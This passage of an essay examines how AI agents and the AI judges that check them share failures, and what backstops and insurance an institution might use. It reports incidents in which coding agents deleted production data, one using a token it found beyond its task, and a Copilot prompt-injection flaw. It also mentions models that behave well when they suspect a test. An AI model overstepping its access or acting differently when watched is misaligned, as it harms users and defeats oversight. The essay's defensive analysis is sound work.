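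Combining programs still helped. When Ron's team formed every possible group of three and let the majority decide, average failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. But one very bad program produced more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

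Voting did little to correct the shared mistakes. About 68% of the trios never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same cases. These results come from a single programming task and only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so the rates could be quite different for other work.

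### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang's study of checks on agents' actions offers some of the best evidence on whether a different kind of check avoids this problem. It used 1,119 proposed actions from three collections, and 560 of these actions were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 rules that matched fixed patterns in an action's text. The other four were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

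Yang used a correlation to measure how much the checks' misses overlapped. The correlation is 1 if two checks miss exactly the same actions and about 0 if their misses are unrelated. The median was 0.43 for pairs of AI judges (range 0.33 to 0.60) and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge (range −0.03 to 0.05). The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairs that included the rules.

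The three Anthropic judges together failed to stop 32 of the dangerous actions. Adding the OpenAI judge would have stopped 13 of those, while adding the rules would have stopped 28.

Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges fail independently. Very few actions got past both, so the estimates are imprecise. Yang set a standard for calling two checks independent before collecting most of the judges' answers again, and no pair met it after adjustment for the number of tests. Yang also could not determine how much of the overlap between judges arose because some actions are hard for any judge. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

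The rules' good result may also depend on familiar examples. When Yang ran the checks on 558 dangerous pieces of code that another team had collected, the rules missed 431 and the three judges missed between 336 and 407 each. The overlap between the rules and the judges on this set was about halfway between complete and none. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker could make the combination much less effective.

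The figures also depend on what happens when a check refers an action to a person. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of any, if referrals count as catches, but an unremarkable 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews the referrals and decides correctly.

### Do safer training methods share weaknesses?

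A developer that wants a trustworthy model can combine several methods of making it behave as intended, known as alignment techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered seven of these and asked whether each might fail under any of seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, including in lost performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
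- Models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behavior in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions under which it might fail |
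|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
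| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are relatively cheap and fit the usual way of building models, but they share five weaknesses. Using all three would therefore give much less protection than using three unrelated techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Only dangerous behavior in new situations clearly threatens both, and Dung and Mai think it could defeat every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but they would be expensive, and competing companies may be unwilling to use them.

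Dung and Mai reached their ratings by theoretical argument, did not estimate how likely any of the conditions are, and call their conclusions exploratory. Some ratings are also uncertain. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, for example, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They left out safety tests and monitoring during use, the safeguards that an institution buying an AI agent can most easily control.

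If Dung and Mai are right, models from two developers may share weaknesses because the developers trained them in the same way. Confirming this inference would require evidence from real models, such as how often they fail at the same tasks.

### Which differences reduce shared errors?

Using models from different developers seems to help a little at most. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on one set of questions, and 2 points more often on the other. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points on the set where they could measure it. Choosing an unrelated model would remove this extra agreement but leave most of the agreement on wrong answers. Having different developers also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions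 they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Studies of programs and of judges both found that AI systems from different sources often fail on the same cases. Ron's team compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. When both programs came from the same coding tool, 65% of the pairs failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% when they came from different tools. The figure was also 55% when the programs were in different programming languages. Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, about as high as between judges from one developer.

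One reason, Ghanem suggests, is that different developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. As evidence, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors.

There is less evidence on whether giving a checker different information helps. Yang tested the DeepSeek judge with and without a written description of each action. In the collection of unfamiliar work, the descriptions reduced the dangerous actions it failed to stop from seven to zero, but in another collection they made no difference. The descriptions often named the danger, which nearly gave away the answer. The experiment shows that a judge can do better with more information, but not that two judges with different information will make different mistakes.

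Non-AI rules have the best support so far, mainly from Yang's near-zero correlations. Ghanem expects similar benefits from other tools that don't use a language model, such as programs that analyze code by a fixed procedure and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. Each catches only some kinds of error. For example, a proof can establish that a payment program meets its specification, but not that the specification is sensible.

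Ghanem also proposes a way to measure how much a checker's weaknesses overlap with those of the agent it checks. An institution would divide the share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses by the share it misses of errors planted from an unrelated source. If the checker misses 30% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a forecast based on the planted errors alone would predict only a third of the undetected failures that occur. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the weaknesses are unrelated. To calculate the ratio, the institution needs a sample of the agent's real errors, including those the checker missed, so it must have another way of finding them.

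## How could an institution that relies on AI agents protect itself?

Vetting will not keep out every faulty agent, and AI checkers tend to miss the same errors, so an institution that uses AI agents needs several kinds of backstop. Some could be modeled on human networks, but no study has tested whether arrangements that protect herders and orphans would also protect the users of AI agents.

### What carries over from human networks

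Of the lessons from human safety nets, the case for varied helpers applies best to AI agents. A lowland herder gains more from adding a highland partner than another lowlander. In Yang's tests, adding fixed rules to a group of AI judges helped more than adding another AI judge. The comparison with herders is an inference, but Yang measured the benefit for agents directly.

Reserves should also carry over, because spare money or a spare copy of a file is useful whatever caused the loss. Ties outside the group, such as a second supplier or a copy of the data held by another company, should carry over too. Like a distant herding partner, they help only if the same disaster does not hit both sides. Both points are inferences from the logic of risk pooling, though some recent incidents support them.

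In osotua, help begins when the person in need asks for it. When an AI agent wrongly refuses someone a refund, that person may likewise know about the mistake before the institution does. This suggests that the person should have a right to reach someone who can correct it. That is an inference, but a British benefits case described below suggests the same.

Other parts of the human safety net probably do not carry over to AI agents. A grandmother who takes in an orphan is helping a relative, and a herder who gives cattle may need some back one day. An AI agent has no comparable stake in the people it serves. Its developer wants to keep customers, but that is a weaker and more distant tie. A herder who refuses a partner may lose that partner, but it is unclear whether the risk of losing a customer affects what an AI agent does. These points about kinship and reputation are also inferences.

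Two other differences have better evidence. Human helpers each judge for themselves whom to trust, whereas a hundred copies of one model amount to a single judgment. Human networks also work slowly. A herd usually shrinks over weeks or months, which leaves time to ask for help, but an agent can do serious damage in seconds. Abdelwahab adds in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Abdelwahab was writing for Railway, a cloud computing company, and reports this as the company's experience, without measurements.

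Institutions have one advantage over families, because software can hold a payment for ten days or restore a deleted file, but nothing can undo a serious injury to a child.

### A refund office

Suppose a public office uses AI agents to decide and pay tax refunds. The agents pay 100,000 refunds a year, averaging $2,000 each, and 1,000 of these are wrong. Without a backstop, the office would lose $2 million a year. The agents also refuse 1,000 people who are owed a refund. These numbers are invented.

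The closest real parallel is data matching by Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which did not involve AI agents. HMRC uses airline passenger data to find people who have moved abroad but still receive Child Benefit, a weekly payment to families. After a trial in 2024, it began a much larger exercise in August 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October and suspended each family's payments immediately. More than 8,000 of the people who lost their payments were eligible for them, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, so the matching itself was worth doing.

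### Limits on what an agent may do

Limiting an agent's authority reduces the loss, whatever goes wrong. The refund office normally pays about $800,000 each working day. It could cap the agents at $5,000 per refund and $1 million per day in total, and send everything else to a person. If a fault made the agents approve every claim, the office could lose at most $1 million a day. But these limits would not stop an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong refund of $2,000, which is well below both.

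Limits on what an agent can do can also protect against attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a document attached to a refund claim. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that allowed a specially written email to expose private data without the user doing anything. The paper recommends giving agents "least-privilege" permissions, meaning only the access a task requires. If an agent has no access to change a claimant's bank details, hidden instructions cannot make it do so.

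An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen without such a limit. PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, and did so with a token, or digital key, that it found elsewhere in the company's files. The volume held the database that customers were using. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

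Abdelwahab reports that the token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its sign-up process did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might have kept the agent away from the live database.

HMRC used a different kind of limit when it restarted its enquiries in March 2026. It opened at most 50 new cases a week, later raising the limit to 100, and monitored the results. If the new process had also been faulty, it would have harmed at most 50 families in the first week, whereas the earlier exercise reached nearly 24,000 in about three months.

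### Time to reverse a mistake

A delay helps only if people or other safeguards use the time to catch mistakes. If the refund office waited ten days before sending money, it could cancel any wrong payment that someone noticed in that time. It would still lose money to mistakes that nobody noticed, and honest claimants would wait longer.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds when they deleted a volume through its website. But the agent sent its command through a programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

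The OECD's entry describes the backups as deleted, but Abdelwahab says the command only made them look unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, which probably limited the damage, though Abdelwahab does not say so outright. Railway has an interest in a reassuring account, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

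An outside copy limited the damage in another case too. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which were later recovered through the file storage service Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a television production's server wiped a finished season and months of work, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy.

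These news stories describe individual accidents, so they cannot show how often agents destroy data or how often backups save it. They do suggest that an agent should not have access to the backups, just as a dishonest treasurer should not have access to a reserve fund.

The right place for the delay depends on who would suffer from the mistake. Holding a refund for ten days protects the office but makes the claimant wait. In the HMRC case, eligible families needed a delay before their payments stopped, and since March 2026 they have had a month to prove their eligibility before that happens.

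### Fixed rules and independent records

Fixed rules can catch duplicate claims, claims in the names of dead people, and refunds larger than the tax a person paid, but the rules miss whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee. Yang's rules, for example, missed about half of the dangerous actions in unfamiliar kinds of work.

A rule can also produce errors. HMRC's data matching picked out people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland, returned to Dublin and drove home looked as if they had never come back. The Home Office, which did the matching, also searched five years of travel data in the 2025 exercise, up from 12 months in the trial the year before. HMRC did not notice the change until after the exercise began, partly because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. So an office that monitors only its overall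 refusal rate could miss a serious change in whom it refuses.

A second system should catch more mistakes if it uses different information from the first. In its 2024 trial, HMRC checked each match against payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. This check cleared 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. It could not clear self-employed people, who do not appear in those records. The refund office could compare each claim with what the claimant's employer had reported. Asking a second AI model to read the same claim form would add less, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Instructions hidden in the form might mislead both models.

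HMRC dropped the early payroll check before it expanded the exercise in 2025. Experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the check required too much judgment for the temporary staff who replaced them. The National Audit Office found that HMRC made this decision without properly considering its effects, and that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. It concluded that removing the check made eligible people more likely to lose their payments. HMRC confirmed 54% of matches as ineligible in the trial and 38% in the larger exercise. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and other changes also make the two figures hard to compare.

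### Human sampling

Reviewing every refund would cancel much of the saving from using agents, but staff could review a random 5%. If they notice 80% of the errors in that sample, they have only a 4% chance of catching any given wrong payment. Sampling is much better at finding a recurring fault. If one fault caused 300 wrong payments in a year, about 15 would be in the sample and reviewers would notice about 12. A fault that caused only ten wrong payments would have a 66% chance of going unnoticed all year.

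Reviewers should reach their own decision before they see the agent's, since people often accept an AI's mistakes. The sample should also include refusals, because an office that checks only payments will never find people it wrongly turned away. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes increasing redundancy when the stakes are high and reducing it when they are low, but presents this as a direction for research, without results. Under this approach, the office could review more of the large refunds, as long as it kept a random sample of the rest.

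### Appeals by the people affected

Appeals catch wrong refusals, which most of the other layers are not designed to find. They catch almost no overpayments, because people seldom complain about receiving too much. They also miss people who give up or don't know they are owed money. If 30% of the 1,000 people who were wrongly refused a refund appealed, and the office corrected 80% of those cases, 240 people would get their money and the other 760 would not.

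Complaints can also reveal a fault faster than sampling. Calls from claimants to HMRC rose during October 2025, and by mid-month it was clear that many eligible people had lost their payments. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It also began to restore some payments automatically and let people prove their eligibility by telephone. It handled over 22,500 calls. No one had planned to use the calls to detect faults, and they revealed this one only after thousands of families had lost income.

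An appeal offers little protection if it is hard to use. HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions to anyone who had traveled to a country in the European Economic Area, and a six-page letter to those who had traveled elsewhere. It also ended the payments of people who did not reply, so some of those it classed as ineligible may have been eligible but found the process too difficult.

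Appeals should go to a person who can look at the evidence afresh and overturn the decision. If the same model decided both the claim and the appeal, it would probably repeat many of its mistakes, though this is an inference from the research on shared errors.

An office that counts only its own money will undervalue appeals, because every successful one costs it a refund. The loss in the formula should therefore include what claimants lose. HMRC mostly measured how much fraud and error it found, and could not tell the National Audit Office the average time eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

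### Which layer matters most?

The expected-loss formula can show how much each layer contributes to preventing wrong payments. Suppose that fixed rules miss 40% of the refund office's 1,000 wrong payments, a second AI system misses 30%, and human sampling misses 96%. If their misses are independent, the expected loss each year is:

1,000 × (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.96) × $2,000 ≈ $230,000

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrong payments come from one mistake in the office's written guidance on tax law. The agents follow the guidance, the second AI system checks claims against it, and programmers used it to write the fixed rules, so both automated checks miss all 300. Human reviewers work from the law itself. On average, about 24 of these payments get through before reviewers notice one, and the office then corrects the guidance. Nothing changes for the other 700 errors.

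| Layers in use | Expected loss if misses are independent | Expected loss with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All three | $230,000 | $209,000 |
| All except fixed rules | $576,000 | $451,000 |
| All except the second AI system | $768,000 | $586,000 |
| All except human sampling | $240,000 | $768,000 |

If misses are independent, the second AI system matters most, because removing it adds $538,000 to the loss. Sampling saves less than $10,000, but its 5,000 reviews would cost $100,000 at $20 each, so the office would be tempted to stop them. With the shared fault, sampling matters most and saves about $559,000.

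Most of that saving depends on the office tracing the mistake to its source. If reviewers only canceled the wrong payments they found, the loss would be about $737,000, and sampling would save just $31,000. Sampling would also save far less if the reviewers had learned the law from the same faulty guidance.

The ten-day delay would make little difference if a fault caused 300 wrong payments spread over a year. It would save about $16,000, because about eight of the 24 payments that got through would still be waiting when reviewers noticed the problem. But if a faulty update caused all 300 in one day, an office without the delay would send all $600,000 before anyone looked. With the delay, reviewers who checked that day's sample within ten days would almost certainly find the fault in time to stop every payment. So sampling matters most when a shared fault causes errors slowly, and an office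 needs both sampling and a delay when it causes them quickly.

### Staff who can take over

If the office has to switch off its agents, it also needs another way to pay refunds. About 400 fall due each working day. If a trained clerk can process 20 a day, five clerks can handle only a quarter of them and will have a backlog of 6,000 after four weeks. They would have to start with people in urgent need. Xing and Lin also suggest that a system in trouble could switch to simpler, more cautious methods. For example, the office might let a conventional program pay the simplest refunds and leave the rest to the clerks.

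The clerks also need to remember how to do the work. The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help spot growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the results. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

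Each period lasted three months. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how often they were sedated. Budzyń's team adjusted for such differences, but Zhou warns that others may remain. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was withdrawn. But the results are also consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors also did no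 worse afterwards, but they were still learning, which could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

An accounting firm is an example closer to the refund office. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with staff at a firm that had used software for seven years to track the value of its fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm retired the software, its accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it. This happened even though the software could explain its calculations and one accountant had the job of keeping colleagues' knowledge up to date. This is a single case, and the evidence is largely what people remembered.

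The refund office could use its human-reviewed sample to maintain these skills. If five clerks shared the 5,000 reviews and decided each claim before seeing the agent's answer, each would work through about four claims a day. The office could also occasionally switch off the agents for a day to see whether the clerks could handle the claims without them. Both ideas are inferences that neither study tested.

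### Rules on fallback and suppliers

Some governments already require parts of this. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* adds that human review should be timely and that seeking a remedy should not involve unnecessary paperwork, a standard that HMRC's 14-page letter would probably not have met.

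The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to consult qualified experts before they launch certain systems and to publish the review or a summary of it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists recourse against decisions among the directive's requirements. The directive's 2021 text also has provisions on contingency and human intervention. But a contingency plan is little use if the staff it names can no longer do the work.

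Banks face more detailed rules about depending on suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Before signing a contract for such a service, firms must consider how easily they could replace the supplier.

A second supplier protects the refund office mainly against outages. If each supplier is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both rely on the same cloud company, and its failures account for 9 of each supplier's 44 hours, the office will still have neither supplier for about 9 hours a year. A second supplier gives much less protection against wrong decisions, since models from different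 developers make many of the same mistakes.

The office should also use the second supplier before it needs to. Hxaro partners kept exchanging gifts in good years, and when one stopped giving, the other had some warning. Similarly, an office that sent 5% of its claims to the second supplier would learn early if that supplier's service had deteriorated. This is an inference. The second supplier's access to taxpayers' records would also create another opportunity for harm.

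### Harm that nobody can undo

The strongest objection to relying on backstops is that some harm happens too fast for them to stop and cannot be reversed. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that another agent destroyed a developer's files at more than 450 per second. No human reviewer could have intervened in time. On this view, institutions must either vet agents well enough to trust them or refuse to delegate the work.

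The objection is right about backstops that act after the event, but some actions seem irreversible only because someone designed the system that way. At Railway, deleting a database was final through one route and reversible for 48 hours through another. An institution can often give itself time to recover by adding a delay or keeping a copy elsewhere.

Other harm is permanent. If an agent sends taxpayers' private records to a stranger, no backup will make them private again. Vetting alone isn't enough to prevent such leaks. If the refund office's agents took 100,000 actions a year and wrongly released records in an average of one in every 100,000, the office would have a 63% chance of at least one leak each year. To reduce that to 1%, it would need an error rate of one in 10 million, and a tester would need about 46 million trials without a leak to be 99% confident of that rate. Even then,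 the result would apply only to that version of the model, and only if it behaved the same way outside the tests.

Refusing to delegate is more dependable here, but the office need not refuse to delegate everything. It can withhold the few powers that could cause permanent harm and let agents do the rest:

| Action | Can the office undo it? | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a small refund | Yes, until the ten-day delay ends | An agent decides, and staff review a sample |
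| Refusing a refund | Yes, but the claimant may suffer meanwhile | An agent decides, with a quick appeal to a person |
| Changing a claimant's bank details | Only until money goes to the new account | The claimant confirms through the old contact details |
| Deleting records | Only if a separate copy exists | Agents have no access |
| Sending records outside the office | No | Agents have no access, and two people must approve |

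When the office withholds a power from an AI agent, the people who keep that power will work more slowly and can also make mistakes or steal, which is why the last row requires two of them. If staff had to approve every action, they would probably start approving without looking, so the office should reserve approval for the rare actions that need it.

The office must also enforce these limits through the system itself, because a written instruction not to delete records works only if the agent follows it. PocketOS's agent was working on a test system, but it found a key to the live one in the company's files.

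## Can the losses AI agents cause be pooled?

Even with all three layers of protection, the refund office would expect to lose about $209,000 a year if the layers share a fault. A large public office could absorb that. A small firm whose agent makes a $1 million mistake might go bankrupt. Like a herder with a single herd, it would be safer if many others shared its losses.

### What an insurer needs

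An insurer needs many separate losses, a way to price them and some protection against careless customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that losses must happen by chance, that the largest possible loss must be limited, and that the insurer and the customer must both find the price acceptable.

Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the firms will lose a total of $10 million in an average year, and no more than $18 million in 99 years out of 100. A pool that collected $18,000 a year from each firm would almost always be able to pay.

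Now suppose that a third of the firms rely on the same AI model. Their whole risk comes from a 1% chance each year that a fault in the model costs every one of them $1 million. Each firm's risk is unchanged, and the average yearly loss is still $10 million. But in a year when the fault occurs, the pool owes about $340 million, including about $7 million for the other firms' separate losses. If it held $18 million, it could pay about 5% of what it owed.

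| | Losses independent | One fault can hit a third of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a one-in-100 bad year | $18 million | $340 million |
| Bad year's loss per member | $18,000 | $340,000 |
| Yearly price per member | $10,640 | $36,400 |

The price in the last row covers the average loss plus an 8% annual return for investors who keep the rest of the bad-year money available. Many firms would refuse to pay $36,400 to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

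Recruiting more firms doesn't help if many of them use the same faulty model. With 10,000 members, the bad year would cost each only about $12,400 if their losses were independent, but still $340,000 if a third of them used that model. Similarly, having more lowland partners doesn't help a lowland herder in a drought, because the drought affects them too.

An average yearly cost can hide the risk of a fault that affects every customer at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives the example of a shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and costs $50,000 per customer. For a provider with 100,000 customers, this adds $50 million to the average yearly cost, but the provider would face it as a single $5 billion bill about once a century.

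### Could one fault really hit a third of the firms?

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses. At least one of them must therefore have more than a quarter. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which offers AI insurance and so gains if firms want more of it.)

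A fault may not affect all of a developer's customers, since each developer offers several models. Trout and colleagues add that most firms building on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup should help in an outage, but a firm has no reason to switch to it if it hasn't noticed that the model is giving wrong answers. No shared fault has yet caused a major insured loss, and Trout and colleagues think the risk of one is currently low or manageable. They expect the risk to grow quickly as firms give agents more important work.

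### Setting a price

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are few claims involving AI agents, and the agents change faster than the records accumulate. Trout and colleagues propose using tests instead. Ordinary tests would estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks on it would show how bad a failure could be. In simplified form:

expected claims = chance of failure per task × average loss × number of tasks

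If an agent made a wrong payment in one task out of 10,000, each wrong payment cost $2,000, and a firm ran 100,000 tasks a year, the expected claims would be $20,000 a year. But an insurer that bases its price on tests will charge too little if the tests understate the harm rate. In the earlier worst case, the agent behaved well whenever it suspected a test, so its measured harm rate was 0.4% while its true rate was 10%. An insurer relying on the measured rate would charge a twenty-fifth of what it needed to cover claims.

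A single price for everyone would also drive away careful firms, which would find it too high, while careless ones would stay. Firms might also become less careful once insured, a problem called moral hazard. An insurer therefore has to find out how each firm uses its agents and keep checking.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, so it often covered losses from AI by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers want to end this "silent" coverage, as they call it, because one AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated AI inspection system on a production line can pass an entire defective run instead of a single faulty unit.

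In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims from people they injure or whose property they damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a description of the exclusions from Verisk, the office's parent company. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Narrower forms exclude only advertising injury, or only injury and damage connected with a firm's products and completed work.

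By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, reviewed filings through July and found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, up from zero in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were already in force. These figures count filings, so they do not show how many customers have lost coverage.

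The broadest exclusion could apply even to minor uses of AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Trades Coverage's head of research warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose coverage for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there have been very few claims so far. Marsh also has an interest in the matter, because brokers make money by finding coverage for clients.

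Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in their policies and clarified the wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually pay after a security event, such as a break-in. An agent can do damage with access its owner gave it, so there may be no attacker or break-in. This might have made the deletion of PocketOS's database hard to classify. Some insurers are also discussing whether to exclude losses that a single model causes at many organizations at once.

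### Policies written for AI agents

A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured sellers' guarantees of how well their AI will perform. Armilla covers errors by models and failures by agents, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million for losses from causes such as false output, leaked data and infringement of intellectual property. Trout and colleagues say the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage.

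Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position or an older policy might apply, 53% of the combinations were covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded. These figures rest largely on marketing material, so the contracts may cover less. No public product covered the combined losses if one model failed at many firms. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures for now. The exclusion protects the insurer, but in the 1,000-firm example it would leave a third of the members with nothing in the year they needed help.

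Even that exclusion may be hard to apply. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the cause could be the underlying model or the way the firm set up the agent. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell which, and the firm could spend years in court over a payout it needed immediately.

Coverage also doesn't closely match past harm. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered fraud using fake audio or video, the most common recent problem. But public reports may miss gradual failures such as drift, and the number of incidents is a poor guide to their cost.

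### Audits bring vetting back

Pooling losses is supposed to reduce the harm from trusting the wrong agent, but an insurer has to decide which agents to trust before covering them. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it also maintains. To be certified, a firm must have specific safeguards and pass outside tests, which testers repeat every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard, is less demanding because it requires firms to test reliability but sets no minimum score.

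Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also ask about human oversight, access controls and plans for handling incidents. A useful check is the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The refund office's agents would break this rule if they read claimants' documents, looked up tax records and sent payments. The office could comply by having a separate system make the payments.

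Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a startup, Harbor, that plans to monitor all of a firm's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk.

An insurer has a better reason to judge carefully than most auditors do, because it pays when it is wrong. American anesthesiology offers a promising precedent. Rising premiums in the 1970s prompted malpractice insurers and doctors to start a project that pooled claims to learn what was going wrong. Insurers then gave discounts of 15 to 25% for safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard these efforts as a major cause of the decline, though medicine improved in other ways too. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information.

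AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a firm could pass every test and still share a fault with thousands of others. In the 1,000-firm example, good audits might halve the number of separate losses without making the $340 million year less likely.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

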